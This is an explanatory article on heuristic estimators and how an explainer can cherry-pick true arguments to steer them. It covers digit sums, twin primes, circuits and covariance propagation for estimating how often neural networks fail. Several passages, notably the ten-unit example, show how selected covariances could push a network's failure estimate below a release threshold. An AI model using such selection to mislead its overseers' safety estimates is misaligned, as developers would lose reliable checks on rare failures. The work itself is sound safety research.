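# Cherry-picking resistance in explanations built from selected arguments

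## What is an explanation built from selected arguments?

An explanation of how an AI model behaves can be a list of true arguments about the model, from which a fixed procedure computes a best guess of some quantity, such as how often the model will fail. Even if every argument is true, the guess can be misleading because it depends on which arguments are included. Cherry-picking means choosing which true arguments to present based on whether they raise or lower the guess. A method of explanation resists cherry-picking to the extent that it prevents such choices from moving the guess far from the truth.

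Much of the theory comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to understand and correct the behaviour of AI systems. The theory started from mathematics, where people often have good reasons to expect an answer long before anyone can prove it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked whether such reasoning could have rules as exact as those of proof. A heuristic argument, in their sense, is a formal list of computations or facts that bears on a quantity without proving its value, and that further arguments can outweigh. A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of heuristic arguments Π and returns a best guess of Y, written G(Y | Π). The explainer is the person, program or AI system that decides what goes into Π.

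A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. A valid proof settles the question for good, so selecting which valid proofs to submit can leave the question open but cannot produce a wrong verdict. An estimator, by contrast, must return a number for every Π, including the empty one, and each new argument may change that number. It also has to combine many arguments, because Alice may have found a reason to expect a high value and Bob a reason to expect a low one, and the estimate should reflect both.

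Neither program looks for arguments of its own. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, which summarizes the group's later work on estimators, states that an estimator only turns the arguments it receives into an estimate. If Bob submits no arguments, the estimate reflects only Alice's.

### Twenty digits

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate the idea with a sum, Y. It is the total of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of each whole number from 101 to 120.

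Before doing any calculation, we have no reason to expect the sixth digit of √101 to be large or small, so it is sensible to give each digit from 0 to 9 the same probability, which makes the average 4.5. Doing the same for the other nineteen roots gives a total of 20 × 4.5 = 90. This is a default estimate, the value the estimator returns for a quantity, or part of one, when it has no argument about it.

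Each argument in the example computes one digit. Since 10.049875² is less than 101 and 10.049876² is more, the sixth digit of √101 after the decimal point must be 5. The estimator then replaces its default of 4.5 for that digit with 5 and keeps the other nineteen defaults.

| Roots computed | Calculation | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| √101 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
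| √101 to √103 | 5 + 4 + 1 + 17 × 4.5 | 86.5 |
| √101 to √104 | 5 + 4 + 1 + 9 + 16 × 4.5 | 91 |
| all twenty | sum of the digits | 78 |

The last figure is the true value, because by then no defaults remain. An argument can also supply partial information. Someone who has shown only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879 has narrowed the digit to 5, 6, 7 or 8. These average 6.5, so the estimate of Y becomes 92.

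The estimator corrects exactly the part that the argument computes and keeps its defaults everywhere else, so a high digit at √104 does not raise the guess for √105. The estimate also does not approach the truth steadily. It starts 12 too high and is 13 too high after four correct calculations. Here the roots arrive in numerical order, but an explainer who could choose which digits to show would have far more control over the result.

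### The presumption of independence

In the digit example the parts simply add up, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the parts have anything to do with one another. Products are harder, and products turn up wherever two conditions must hold at once. For any two uncertain quantities,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where E stands for the average and Cov for the covariance: the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means, which is zero if they are independent. The separate averages are often easy to find. The covariance can be hopeless, since it depends on every way in which X and Y might hang together. The presumption of independence sets it to zero until an argument shows a relation, which leaves E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] as the default. For events the same rule reads: the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A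 times the probability of B.

Christiano and colleagues regard zero as an almost inevitable choice for anyone committed to making some guess, since without information there is no reason to prefer a positive relation to a negative one. They also show that an obvious alternative, always estimating the midpoint of the range the arguments can prove, fails. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The product AB lies between 0 and 1, so its midpoint is 1/2. The same is true of A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). Exactly one of these four products must equal 1, so their true sum is 1, but the four midpoints add up to 2. The presumption of independence assigns 1/4 to each product, which gives the correct sum of 1.

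It also has a good record in practice, though the evidence is soft. The same authors sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than 75% of the conjectures. They were assessing their own work, as they admit, and had no good way to control for bias without a formal estimator.

Their main illustration is the twin prime conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 17 and 19. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the same is true of the number 2 above it. Nobody knows how to compute the probability that both are prime. If we presume independence, that probability is about 1/ln²N, so we should expect about N/ln²N twin pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N grows,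 so presuming independence again, this time between different pairs, gives the conjecture a probability of 1.

As of September 2026, mathematicians still had no proof, according to CHIP's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), a Polish technology news report. The best result then was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, a bound OpenAI reached with its model GPT-6 Astra.

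The estimate N/ln²N needs correcting because the chances that x and x+2 are prime are not independent. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x+2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 multiplies the estimate by 3/4, because the chance that 3 divides neither number is 1/3, where independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For 5 the factor is 15/16, and for larger primes it approaches 1. Together, these factors raise the original estimate by about 30%, to roughly 1.32 × N/ln²N. Number theorists expect no further correction of any size, and the numerical data agree, but this too is unproved. An estimator given only the argument about odd numbers would return twice the original estimate, which is less accurate than making no correction.

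The same reasoning fails for pairs of primes of the form (x, x+1). The presumption of independence again gives an estimate of about N/ln²N pairs up to N and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so (2, 3) is the only such pair. Taking this into account lowers the probability from 1 to 0.

Christiano and colleagues credit the principle to the mathematician Terence Tao, who in 2012 described it as two heuristics. The basic heuristic is to expect events to behave as if they were independent when there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. The advanced heuristic is for events that have some obvious correlation but no other suspected ones. It is to expect them to behave as if they were independent once the cause of the obvious correlation is accounted for. The 30% correction applies the advanced heuristic, since it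 accounts for shared remainders on division by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and treats the rest as independent.

Both rules depend on the word "obvious". A working mathematician judges what is obvious, but a formal estimator cannot. For an estimator, the known relations are those given by the arguments in Π, so the explainer decides what to take into account.

### Bad luck and overlooked relations

An estimate built this way can be wrong for two reasons, and one is chance. Each number between 10,000 and 10,100 has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of starting a twin pair, so we should expect about one pair. There are actually four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If the pairs fell at random with an average of one, we would see four or more about 2% of the time, or a little over 4% of the time once the 30% correction raises the average to 1.3. Such a count is a little unusual, but it gives us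 no reason to suspect a hidden law.

The other reason is an overlooked relation, such as the one between x and x+1. The paper calls this openness to revision defeasibility and treats it as the more important of the two. The probabilities from a heuristic argument measure only chance and don't allow for overlooked relations, which is how a false statement about neighbouring primes could receive a probability of 1.

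Fermat's last theorem is a more serious example. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Under the presumption of independence, solutions for cubes almost surely exist, though they should be very sparse. But an algebraic formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none. This relation, which took real mathematical work to find, lowers the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

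For fourth powers, the arguments change the estimate less. The raw presumption gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case by hand lowers this to 2.3%, and allowing for the fact that solutions come in families of multiples lowers it to 1.4%. Observing that the relevant numbers bunch together at the lower end of their range then raises it to 1.7%, and looking at remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. There are no solutions, so the last two arguments moved the estimate in the wrong direction, even though they were as sound as the first two.

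An explainer can exploit either source of error, by showing only the chance deviations that point one way, as with hand-picked digits, or by not mentioning a relation.

### A circuit with one missing relation

Estimators are hard to study in number theory because the true answers are often unknown. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying them on Boolean circuits, which combine inputs of 0 or 1 through simple logical operations to produce a single output of 0 or 1. The quantity to estimate is the probability that the output is 1 when each input is set by a fair coin flip.

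The paper's small example has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The following circuit reproduces its values. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is.

- P is (z₁ OR z₂) AND (z₁ XOR z₃).
- Q is (z₂ OR z₃) AND (z₁ XOR z₃).
- The output is P XOR Q.

The simplest estimator assumes independence at every gate and works downwards. Each OR gate outputs 1 with probability 3/4 and the XOR gate with probability 1/2, so the estimate for each of P and Q is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The output is 1 when exactly one of P and Q is 1, which has an estimated probability of 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, just under one half.

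Three inputs give only eight cases to try. The output is 1 only for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true value is 2/8, or 16/64. The estimate is nearly twice the true value.

The whole error comes from leaving out the covariance of P and Q. The figures of 3/8 for P and for Q are exact, but P and Q share the input z₁ XOR z₃, so they tend to be 1 together. Both equal 1 in two cases out of eight, or 16/64, where independence predicts 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64, so their covariance is 7/64. Leaving it out makes the estimates for "only P" and "only Q" each too high by 7/64. The output estimate is therefore too high by 14/64, and the correct value is 30/64 − 14/64 = 16/64. An argument that supplied this covariance would fix the estimate, but a reader can't tell from the figure of 30/64 alone that the covariance is missing.

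### What a good estimator should satisfy

For an exact theory it is not enough that an estimator does well on examples. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that they would want from any reasonable one:

- Constants: the estimate of a written-out number is that number, whatever the arguments.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) equals a × G(X | Π) + b × G(Y | Π).
- Respect for proofs: a proof that X is at least zero has a matching argument which, once it is in Π, keeps the estimate of X from falling below zero, whatever else Π contains.
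- Irrelevant arguments: adding an argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- Repetition and order: stating an argument twice, or shuffling the arguments, changes nothing.
- Presumption of independence: if nothing in Π relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two separate estimates.

Some of these six requirements block the simplest tricks. An explainer gains nothing by repeating a favourite point, putting it last or padding the list with irrelevant arguments. If somebody has supplied a proved limit, no number of other arguments can push the estimate past it. But none of the six restricts which relevant arguments the explainer leaves out. The paper deliberately does not require each added argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because its authors do not think any estimator could meet that requirement.

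Even the six are hard to satisfy together, and two of them, on irrelevant arguments and on the presumption itself, have no exact statement yet. In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator with all six. Their best candidate fails on respect for proofs, because presuming that an unknown covariance is zero can give an impossible result. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself). The arguments show that X and Y have covariance 0.9, and that Y and Z do too, but don't give the covariance of X and Z. Setting it to zero makes the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² equal to −1.2, but a square cannot have a negative average. X and Z must be related because both follow Y so closely, and the crude form of the presumption does not account for this.

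Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, made progress on part of the problem by constructing an efficient estimator for Boolean circuits that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs. Its probability estimates can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Neyman also proved that no efficient estimator with both properties can always stay within that range unless P = PP. That equality would let a computer, among other things, quickly decide whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs, which complexity theorists do not believe is possible.

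### Why anyone wants this for neural networks

ARC is interested in this because of rare failures. Suppose a neural network is about to be widely used, and a second program can check any output, returning 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. Y is then the probability of a 1 on a random input to the network. Developers would like to know Y even when it is tiny, because a widely used network handles a vast number of inputs.

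The usual way to estimate how often a network fails is to test it on many inputs and count the failures, but this works badly when failures are rare. Mark Xu of ARC said in an interview with Daniel Filan that a million test inputs without a disaster show only that disasters are not much more common than one in a million. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the true probability is below 1/N, an estimate from N samples has a larger typical error than simply answering "zero". Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, which is infeasible, but for many circuits a short heuristic argument can distinguish them.

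A formal proof would settle the matter, but it must rule out every way the network's parts could interact to make the claim false. The Alignment Research Center judged in 2024 that proving tight bounds on the interesting behaviours of large networks was out of reach. Interpretability research tries to describe a network's inner workings in terms people can follow, so it depends on such a description existing. Jenner (2022) places heuristic arguments between proof and interpretability in *ARC paper*, an outside summary. On this account, a machine can check heuristic arguments, so nobody has to understand them, and they don't have to provide certainty, so they may be much easier to find than proofs.

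There is now some evidence that the approach can work in a restricted setting. Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights. They used the weights to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold, without running any inputs through the network. With about as much computation as running 5,700 samples, their method kept the typical error under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times too small for that many samples to detect. This result holds for networks with random weights, where the presumption that most parts are unrelated is close to true.

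Training builds relations into the network, so its weights are far from random, and an estimator that assumes independence will miss these relations unless an argument points them out. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the group's current plans, proposes to watch the training process, record each piece of structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator as advice. The plan rests on a conviction that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is a reason that an argument could state. Nobody has proved this in general, and according to the post, ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding structure and giving it to the estimator. If the plan works, the part of the system that watches training and writes the advice will be the explainer, and the estimate of how often the network fails will depend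 on what that part passes on.

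## How can true arguments alone push an estimate to a chosen value?

An explainer can mislead an estimator with a single valid proof. Christiano and colleagues (2022) show this with three numbers, A, B and C, each equal to +1 or −1. Nobody knows which, so the default estimate is 0 for each number and for the sum A + B + C. Then somebody proves that A = 1, and the estimate of the sum rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

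The property that fails here is monotonic improvement, which the paper deliberately left off its list of requirements. In symbols, a new argument π about a quantity X would have to satisfy

|G(X | Π, π) − X| ≤ |G(X | Π) − X|.

Even an ideal reasoner would lack this property, because raising the estimate to 1 is the right response to the proof. Once we know that A = 1, the four combinations of B and C are equally likely, and they make the sum 3, 1, 1 or −1. The new estimate of 1 is closer to the sum than the old estimate of 0 in three cases and further away in one, and its average squared error is 2 rather than 3.

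These odds hold if nobody looked at the answers before deciding what to prove. An explainer who knows A, B and C can choose the argument that misleads. Unless all three values have the same sign, one of them has the opposite sign to the total, and showing only that one moves the estimate the wrong way. The signs differ in six of the eight possible combinations, so an argument chosen to mislead makes the estimate worse three times in four, compared with one time in four for an argument chosen at random.

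A reader who relies only on proved limits avoids this problem. Before any proof, the sum must lie between −3 and 3. After the proof that A = 1, it must lie between −1 and 3, a range that still includes the true value, −1. Further valid proofs can narrow the range, but they can't widen it or exclude the true value.

In the search for small gaps between primes, a new valid proof can lower the proven limit but cannot raise it, so a reader of the proofs can ignore any rivalry among the researchers. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that some gap of less than 70 million occurs infinitely often, and by 2014 mathematicians had lowered the limit to 246. CHIP reports that in the summer of 2026 the mathematician Stadlmann reached 240 and published quickly, partly because of reports that OpenAI might be working on something similar. Within three days researchers at Axiom Math had used Stadlmann's ideas to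 reach 212, and OpenAI later reached 186.

An estimator has to output a single number, though. Even if it uses the midpoint of the proved range, its estimate moves from 0 to 1 when somebody proves that A = 1, which is the same mistake as before.

### Picking digits

An explainer has more choice with the twenty digits in Christiano and colleagues' 2024 example, which come from the square roots of 101 to 120. In order, the digits are 5, 4, 1, 9, 0, 0, 0, 4, 6, 8, 3, 5, 5, 8, 5, 9, 3, 0, 2 and 1. They add up to 78, and the default estimate of their sum is 90. An explainer who has worked out all twenty in advance can choose which ones to show.

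Nine of the digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. If the explainer shows only these nine, the estimate is 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. The other eleven digits add up to 18, and showing only those gives 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. So two explainers who report only correct digits can lead an estimator to answers that differ by 51.

An explainer can also aim for a value in between. Each digit shown moves the estimate by the difference between that digit and 4.5. These differences range in size from 0.5 to 4.5, and enough of them are small that the explainer can reach any multiple of 0.5 from 58.5 to 109.5. To get exactly 100, for example, the explainer can show the 9s from √104 and √116 and the 5s from √101 and √112, since 28 + 16 × 4.5 = 100. All four calculations are correct, and anyone can check them.

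Using only proved limits would be safe here too, but not very informative, because we can prove only that the sum lies between 60 and 159 from the nine high digits.

### Deductive and inductive updates

The default estimate lets the explainer mislead, but it also limits the error. The nine high digits average about 6.7, so a reader who assumes that the other eleven are similar would estimate a sum of 133.3 for all twenty. That is much further from 78 than the estimator's result.

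| Digits shown | Estimate using the default of 4.5 | Estimate by extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| only the 9 from √104 | 94.5 | 180 |
| the nine digits of 5 or more | 109.5 | 133.3 |
| the eleven digits below 5 | 58.5 | 32.7 |
| all twenty | 78 | 78 |

The two columns correspond to two ways of learning from an example, which Christiano and colleagues call deductive and inductive. A deductive update changes only what the argument computes, which is how the estimator treats the digits. For a sum of n terms with a default of m for each, the estimate after seeing some of them is therefore

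n × m + the total of (shown value − m) over the terms shown.

An inductive update also changes the guess about the unseen terms, because whatever made the seen ones high probably affects the others too. The size of the update depends on how many examples the reader has already seen and what they believed beforehand. Straight extrapolation is the extreme case, in which the examples replace the earlier belief.

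Inductive updates are usually much larger than deductive ones, and with fairly chosen examples they are often much better. Suppose a sum has 2²⁵⁶ terms, somebody picks 1,000 of them at random, and every one equals 7. The obvious estimate for the whole sum is 7 × 2²⁵⁶. A purely deductive estimator with a default of 0 would raise its estimate only to 7,000, despite overwhelming evidence that all or nearly all the terms equal 7.

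But that evidence depends on the terms having been chosen at random. If an explainer had searched through the terms for 1,000 sevens, those sevens would tell us very little about the other terms. The deductive estimator does less badly with picked digits because it doesn't rely on the examples being typical, as an inductive update does. It needs only the fact that each example belongs to the sum. One digit can never move its estimate by more than 4.5, however the explainer chose it. Its estimate is still wrong because it keeps guessing 4.5 for each of the eleven missing digits, which average 1.6. A reader who knew why the explainer had left them out could correct for that.

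Christiano and colleagues prefer deductive estimators mainly because they want an estimate that helps to explain why a quantity has the value it does, rather than for protection from picked examples. Suppose someone runs a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time. This is strong evidence that the circuit nearly always outputs 1, and they find it more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, since there is no overlooked relation to worry about. But it doesn't explain what about the circuit produces the 1s. The same test would work equally well on a circuit scrambled to hide its workings.

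They compare deductive and inductive reasoning to following a chain of causes in different directions. The circuit's design determines certain facts about it, and these facts determine the output for each input. Deductive reasoning works forwards from the design, while inductive reasoning starts from observed outputs and infers that something further back must explain them. The difference doesn't depend on randomness itself, since replacing the random inputs with a fixed list from some complicated formula would give much the same estimate and explain no more.

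Nobody has an exact definition of a deductive estimator, and a heuristic estimator, as generally defined, doesn't have to be deductive. A program that runs random tests and reports the average would count as a heuristic estimator. The researchers expect realistic reasoning to need both deductive and inductive updates. They concentrate on the deductive kind partly because they think it is simpler and because there is already a large literature on the inductive kind.

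### Many small terms

With twenty digits, the cherry-picked estimates miss the true value by about 20 in one direction and 30 in the other. The problem gets worse as the number of terms grows, even if each term matters less.

Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01, with signs that look random. The default estimate for each term is 0, so the estimate of the total is 0. This is a good estimate because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. One sign typically outnumbers the other by about 100 terms, so the true total is typically about 1 or −1. But around 5,000 of the terms are positive, and an explainer who shows only those will push the estimate to about 50.

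The error arises because the sum of all the terms typically grows more slowly than the sum an explainer can reach by selecting only the positive ones. With n random signs, the surplus on one side grows like √n, but the number of positive terms grows like n/2. Even if we shrink the terms as n grows, so that the true total keeps the same typical size, the explainer can push the estimate further.

| Number of terms | Size of each | Typical size of the true total | Estimate from the positive terms alone |
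|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 500 |

Christiano and colleagues state the general rule that when a sum of n terms has typical size ε, selecting terms can produce an error of the order of ε√n. Here too, the explainer can stop adding terms once the estimate reaches the chosen value. Reaching 10 takes 1,000 positive terms, a tenth of all the terms. A random tenth would typically move the estimate by only about 0.3.

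A reader who checks the arguments one at a time won't notice the cherry-picking, because each argument moves the estimate by only 0.01. An inductive reader would again do worse, because they would extrapolate from the first positive term alone to a total of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

### A sum that an explainer can drive to any value

In a finite sum, the explainer eventually runs out of positive terms. Christiano and colleagues remove this limit with an infinite sum,

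X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …,

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 and s is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1. They assume that the signs show no pattern and that the only way to learn a sign is to compute it. The default for every term is therefore 0.

If we treat the signs as independent coin flips, the true value of X is almost certainly finite. The products of different terms average to zero, so the average of X² is the sum of the squares of the terms, 1/1²ˢ + 1/2²ˢ + 1/3²ˢ + …, which is finite because 2s is greater than 1. For s = 2/3 the sum is about 3.6, so X typically has a size of about √3.6, or 1.9.

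About half the signs are positive, so the positive terms alone add up to roughly half of 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which is infinite when s is less than 1. The negative terms likewise add up to minus infinity. X is finite only because the positive and negative terms cancel as we add them, and an explainer can leave out the terms that do the cancelling.

For s = 2/3, showing the positive terms among the first 300,000 takes the estimate to about 100. Reaching 200 requires going about eight times as far, to 2.4 million. Higher values take many more terms, but the estimate has no upper limit, and the explainer can start from any set of terms the estimator has already seen. To get close to a chosen value, the explainer shows positive terms until the estimate passes it and then stops. The overshoot is no larger than the last term shown, and terms far along the sum are arbitrarily small.

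Mathematicians have known a version of this effect since the nineteenth century. A series converges conditionally if it has a finite sum but would become infinite if we made all its terms positive. The standard example is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …,

which adds up to about 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Bernhard Riemann proved that by changing the order of the terms in such a series we can make it add up to any number at all.

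To reach 1.5, we add positive terms until the total passes 1.5, which happens at 1 + 1/3 + 1/5, or about 1.533. Then we add negative terms until the total falls below 1.5. One is enough, since subtracting 1/2 leaves 1.033. Five more positive terms, from 1/7 to 1/15, bring the total to 1.522, and subtracting 1/4 leaves 1.272. We can always cross 1.5 again because the positive and negative terms each have an infinite total. The amounts by which we overshoot and undershoot 1.5 shrink towards zero because the terms do. Every term of the original series appears exactly once, and the new sum is 1.5.

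Our explainer's method differs somewhat from Riemann's rearrangement, which eventually uses every term. A list of arguments is finite, and shuffling it would not change the result of an estimator that ignores order. But if we stop a rearrangement at any point, the terms used so far are a selection, and an estimator with a default of 0 for the rest will return their total. The series above would not mislead the estimator, because the pattern in its signs is easy to see, but no such pattern is available in the sum X.

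If the terms shrink fast enough, selection can only move the estimate within a fixed range. With s = 2, the sizes of the terms add up to about 1.64, so the series converges absolutely, meaning that its sum would be finite even if every term were positive. Rearranging the terms then doesn't change the sum, and no selection of them can push the estimate above about 1.64 or below about −1.64.

### Choosing what to condition on

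In these sums, each argument gives the exact value of one term. An argument can also be true but deliberately vague, which gives the explainer more power over the estimate. The sixth decimal digit of √105 is 0, so it is true that the digit is 0, 7, 8 or 9. An estimator that treats these four possibilities as equally likely will raise its guess for the digit from 4.5 to 6. If the explainer had shown the digit itself, the guess would have dropped to 0.

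If the explainer picks the true statement of this type that gives the highest estimate for each of the twenty digits, the estimate of their sum rises to 142.5. Giving exact digits could not raise it above 109.5. With these statements, the estimator has an argument about every digit and doesn't use the default of 4.5 for any of them.

Using a fact this way is called conditioning on it. We discard the possibilities it rules out and keep the relative odds of the rest. Mathematicians do something similar when they reason about primes with a random model. Harald Cramér's model, the best known, replaces the primes with a random set that includes each whole number x above 1 with probability 1/ln x. If a statement is very likely to hold for the random set, mathematicians treat that as evidence that it holds for the primes.

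Cramér's model alone misses the 30% correction to the number of twin primes because it treats even and odd numbers alike. An obvious fix is to condition on what we know, such as that every prime above 2 is odd.

This suggests a general rule: let anyone prove any property of the primes, then treat the primes as a random set with that property. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues warn that such a rule would trivially produce arbitrary conclusions. They don't give an example, but it is easy to construct one. Pick two numbers N and M, with M the larger, and consider this statement about a set of whole numbers:

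*Either the members of the set up to M are exactly the primes up to M, or the set has no twin pairs between N and M.*

The statement is trivially true of the primes, because the set of primes up to M equals itself. With N = 10,000 and M = 10,100, we can ask how a random set from Cramér's model could satisfy the same statement.

- It could have no twin pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. The model expects only about 1.2 pairs there, so this happens about a third of the time.
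- It could match the primes all the way up to 10,100. For this it must include all 1,240 primes and leave out thousands of other numbers. The probability is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Conditioning keeps the relative odds of these two possibilities, so a random set that satisfies the statement almost certainly has no twin pairs in the range, although the primes actually have four. The trick also works for much larger values of M, because the probability of avoiding twin pairs falls roughly like e to the power −M/ln²M, while the probability of matching every prime falls at least as fast as e to the power −M/ln M, which is far smaller when M is large.

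We can replace the clause about twin pairs with almost anything. Suppose the statement is instead that the set either matches the primes up to 10,100 or contains every whole number from 10,000 to 10,100. This is also true of the primes, for the same reason. The probability that a random set contains all 101 numbers is about 1 in 10⁹⁷, which is still vastly greater than the probability that it matches the primes. So the rule leads us to conclude that all 101 numbers are prime, including the even ones.

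The explainer has only weakened a true statement, A, to "A or B", which logic always allows. A alone would settle the question, but it is so improbable under the random model that conditioning on "A or B" gives nearly all the weight to B. The explainer has left out information within a single statement, and a proof checker would still accept it.

A number theorist would quickly accept the correction for odd numbers and reject the statement about twin pairs, but the rule behind that judgement is harder to write down. Even deciding when Cramér's model applies takes informal judgement, which Christiano and colleagues give as one reason for wanting something better. They note that there are many simple ways to formalize heuristic arguments more generally, but that most depend on similar judgement calls. In 2022 they believed that every fully precise estimator then available would also accept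 spurious arguments for false conclusions.

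## How does selection steer an estimate of a neural network's output?

The explainer of a plain sum chooses which terms to show, but the parts of a neural network feed into one another, so there the explainer chooses which relations between the parts to mention. Christiano and colleagues studied this with arithmetic circuits, which start from a few input numbers and repeatedly add or multiply values they already have. A neural network also mostly adds and multiplies, but it passes each of its units (the numbers it computes along the way) through a simple non-linear function. The circuit's inputs z₁, z₂ and so on are independent draws from the standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1), and the aim is to estimate the average output.

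### From means to covariances

The simplest method, mean propagation, works through the circuit the same way as the independence-based estimate for the Boolean circuit. It adds the means of A and B to get the mean of A + B, and multiplies them to get the mean of A × B.

The rule for products fails when A and B share a variable. In (z₁ + z₂) × (1 + z₂), the factors have means 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0. The true mean is 1, because both factors contain z₂ and the mean of z₂² is 1.

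Covariance propagation also keeps an estimate of each value's variance and of the covariance of every pair. If μ stands for a mean, C for the new value and D for any earlier value, the rules are:

| | C = A + B | C = A × B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of C | μ(A) + μ(B) | μ(A)μ(B) + Cov(A, B) |
| Cov(C, D) | Cov(A, D) + Cov(B, D) | μ(B)Cov(A, D) + μ(A)Cov(B, D) |
| Variance of C | Var(A) + Var(B) + 2Cov(A, B) | Var(A)Var(B) + Cov(A, B)² + μ(A)²Var(B) + μ(B)²Var(A) + 2μ(A)μ(B)Cov(A, B) |

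In the example, these rules give the two factors a covariance of 1, so the estimated mean of their product is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

The rules for sums and for the mean of a product are exact. The last two entries in the right-hand column hold only if A, B and D jointly follow a bell curve. Christiano and colleagues assume this because, of all distributions with given means and covariances, the bell curve has the highest entropy, meaning it adds the least further structure. They found that the method often gave much more reasonable results than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, but they give no figures. It is also easy to construct circuits on which the method does worse than no estimate at all.

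Covariance propagation also takes a lot of computation. A layer of 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs, and for a circuit of n values the work grows like n². Sparse covariance propagation avoids most of this work by tracking only some pairs, which the explainer chooses. An argument is a list of these pairs. The estimator applies the same rules but computes only the covariances on the list, and uses zero for any others the rules require. If several people submit lists, the estimator merges them.

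A short list of pairs is sometimes enough. Suppose each unit's input weights are a slightly rotated version of its neighbour's. Covariances between units then shrink quickly with distance along the layer, so a list of nearby pairs captures almost everything that matters. But the estimator can't distinguish this list from one picked to mislead. The explainer states no numbers that could be false, because it only names pairs and the estimator does the arithmetic.

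### Ten units and 45 pairs

An invented example shows how much a list can do. A layer has ten units, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network's output is the square of their sum. The ten units form 45 pairs, of which 23 have a covariance of +0.1 and 22 a covariance of −0.1. The mean of the squared sum is the ten variances plus twice the total of the covariances:

10 + 2 × (23 × 0.1 − 22 × 0.1) = 10.2.

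| Pairs on the list | Estimate |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| the 23 positive pairs | 14.6 |
| the 22 negative pairs | 5.6 |
| all 45 | 10.2 |

The estimate is 0.2 too low with no arguments and can be 4.4 too high with 23 correct ones. Each pair moves the estimate by 0.2, so an explainer can reach any value from 5.6 to 14.6 in steps of 0.2. If a developer would release the network only with an estimate below 8, listing 11 negative pairs would be enough to bring it below that threshold. The effect grows with the size of the layer, as it does for sums. With 100 units and covariances of ±0.01, listing only the positive pairs would raise the estimate from 100 to about 150.

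In this example, the estimator gets each listed covariance exactly right. Deeper in a network it may not, because the rules compute each covariance from earlier ones, and some of those may be missing. An explainer can therefore distort a pair's covariance even while listing that pair. For example, if u = z₁ + z₂ and v = z₁ − z₂, then Cov(u, v) = Cov(u, z₁) − Cov(u, z₂) = 1 − 1 = 0. If the explainer lists (u, v) and (u, z₁) but not (u, z₂), the estimator computes 1 − 0 = 1 instead. It then estimates the mean of (u + v)² as 2 + 2 + 2 × 1 = 6, although u + v = 2z₁ and the true mean is 4. If the explainer omits (u, z₁) instead, the estimate is 2.

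### Why tracking every pair is not enough

If the estimator tracks all the pairs, the explainer has nothing left to choose, and for many networks the n² computation is feasible. But some relations don't show up in any pair. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let C = A × B. Each pair of these is independent, so all three covariances are zero, and covariance propagation estimates the average of A × B × C as 0. The true average is 1, because the product equals A² × B².

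Cumulants measure such relations. The cumulant of a single value is its mean, and that of a pair is its covariance. For three values X, Y and Z, the cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is whatever remains of the average product after we account for the means and covariances:

E[XYZ] = μ(X)μ(Y)μ(Z) + μ(X)Cov(Y, Z) + μ(Y)Cov(X, Z) + μ(Z)Cov(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

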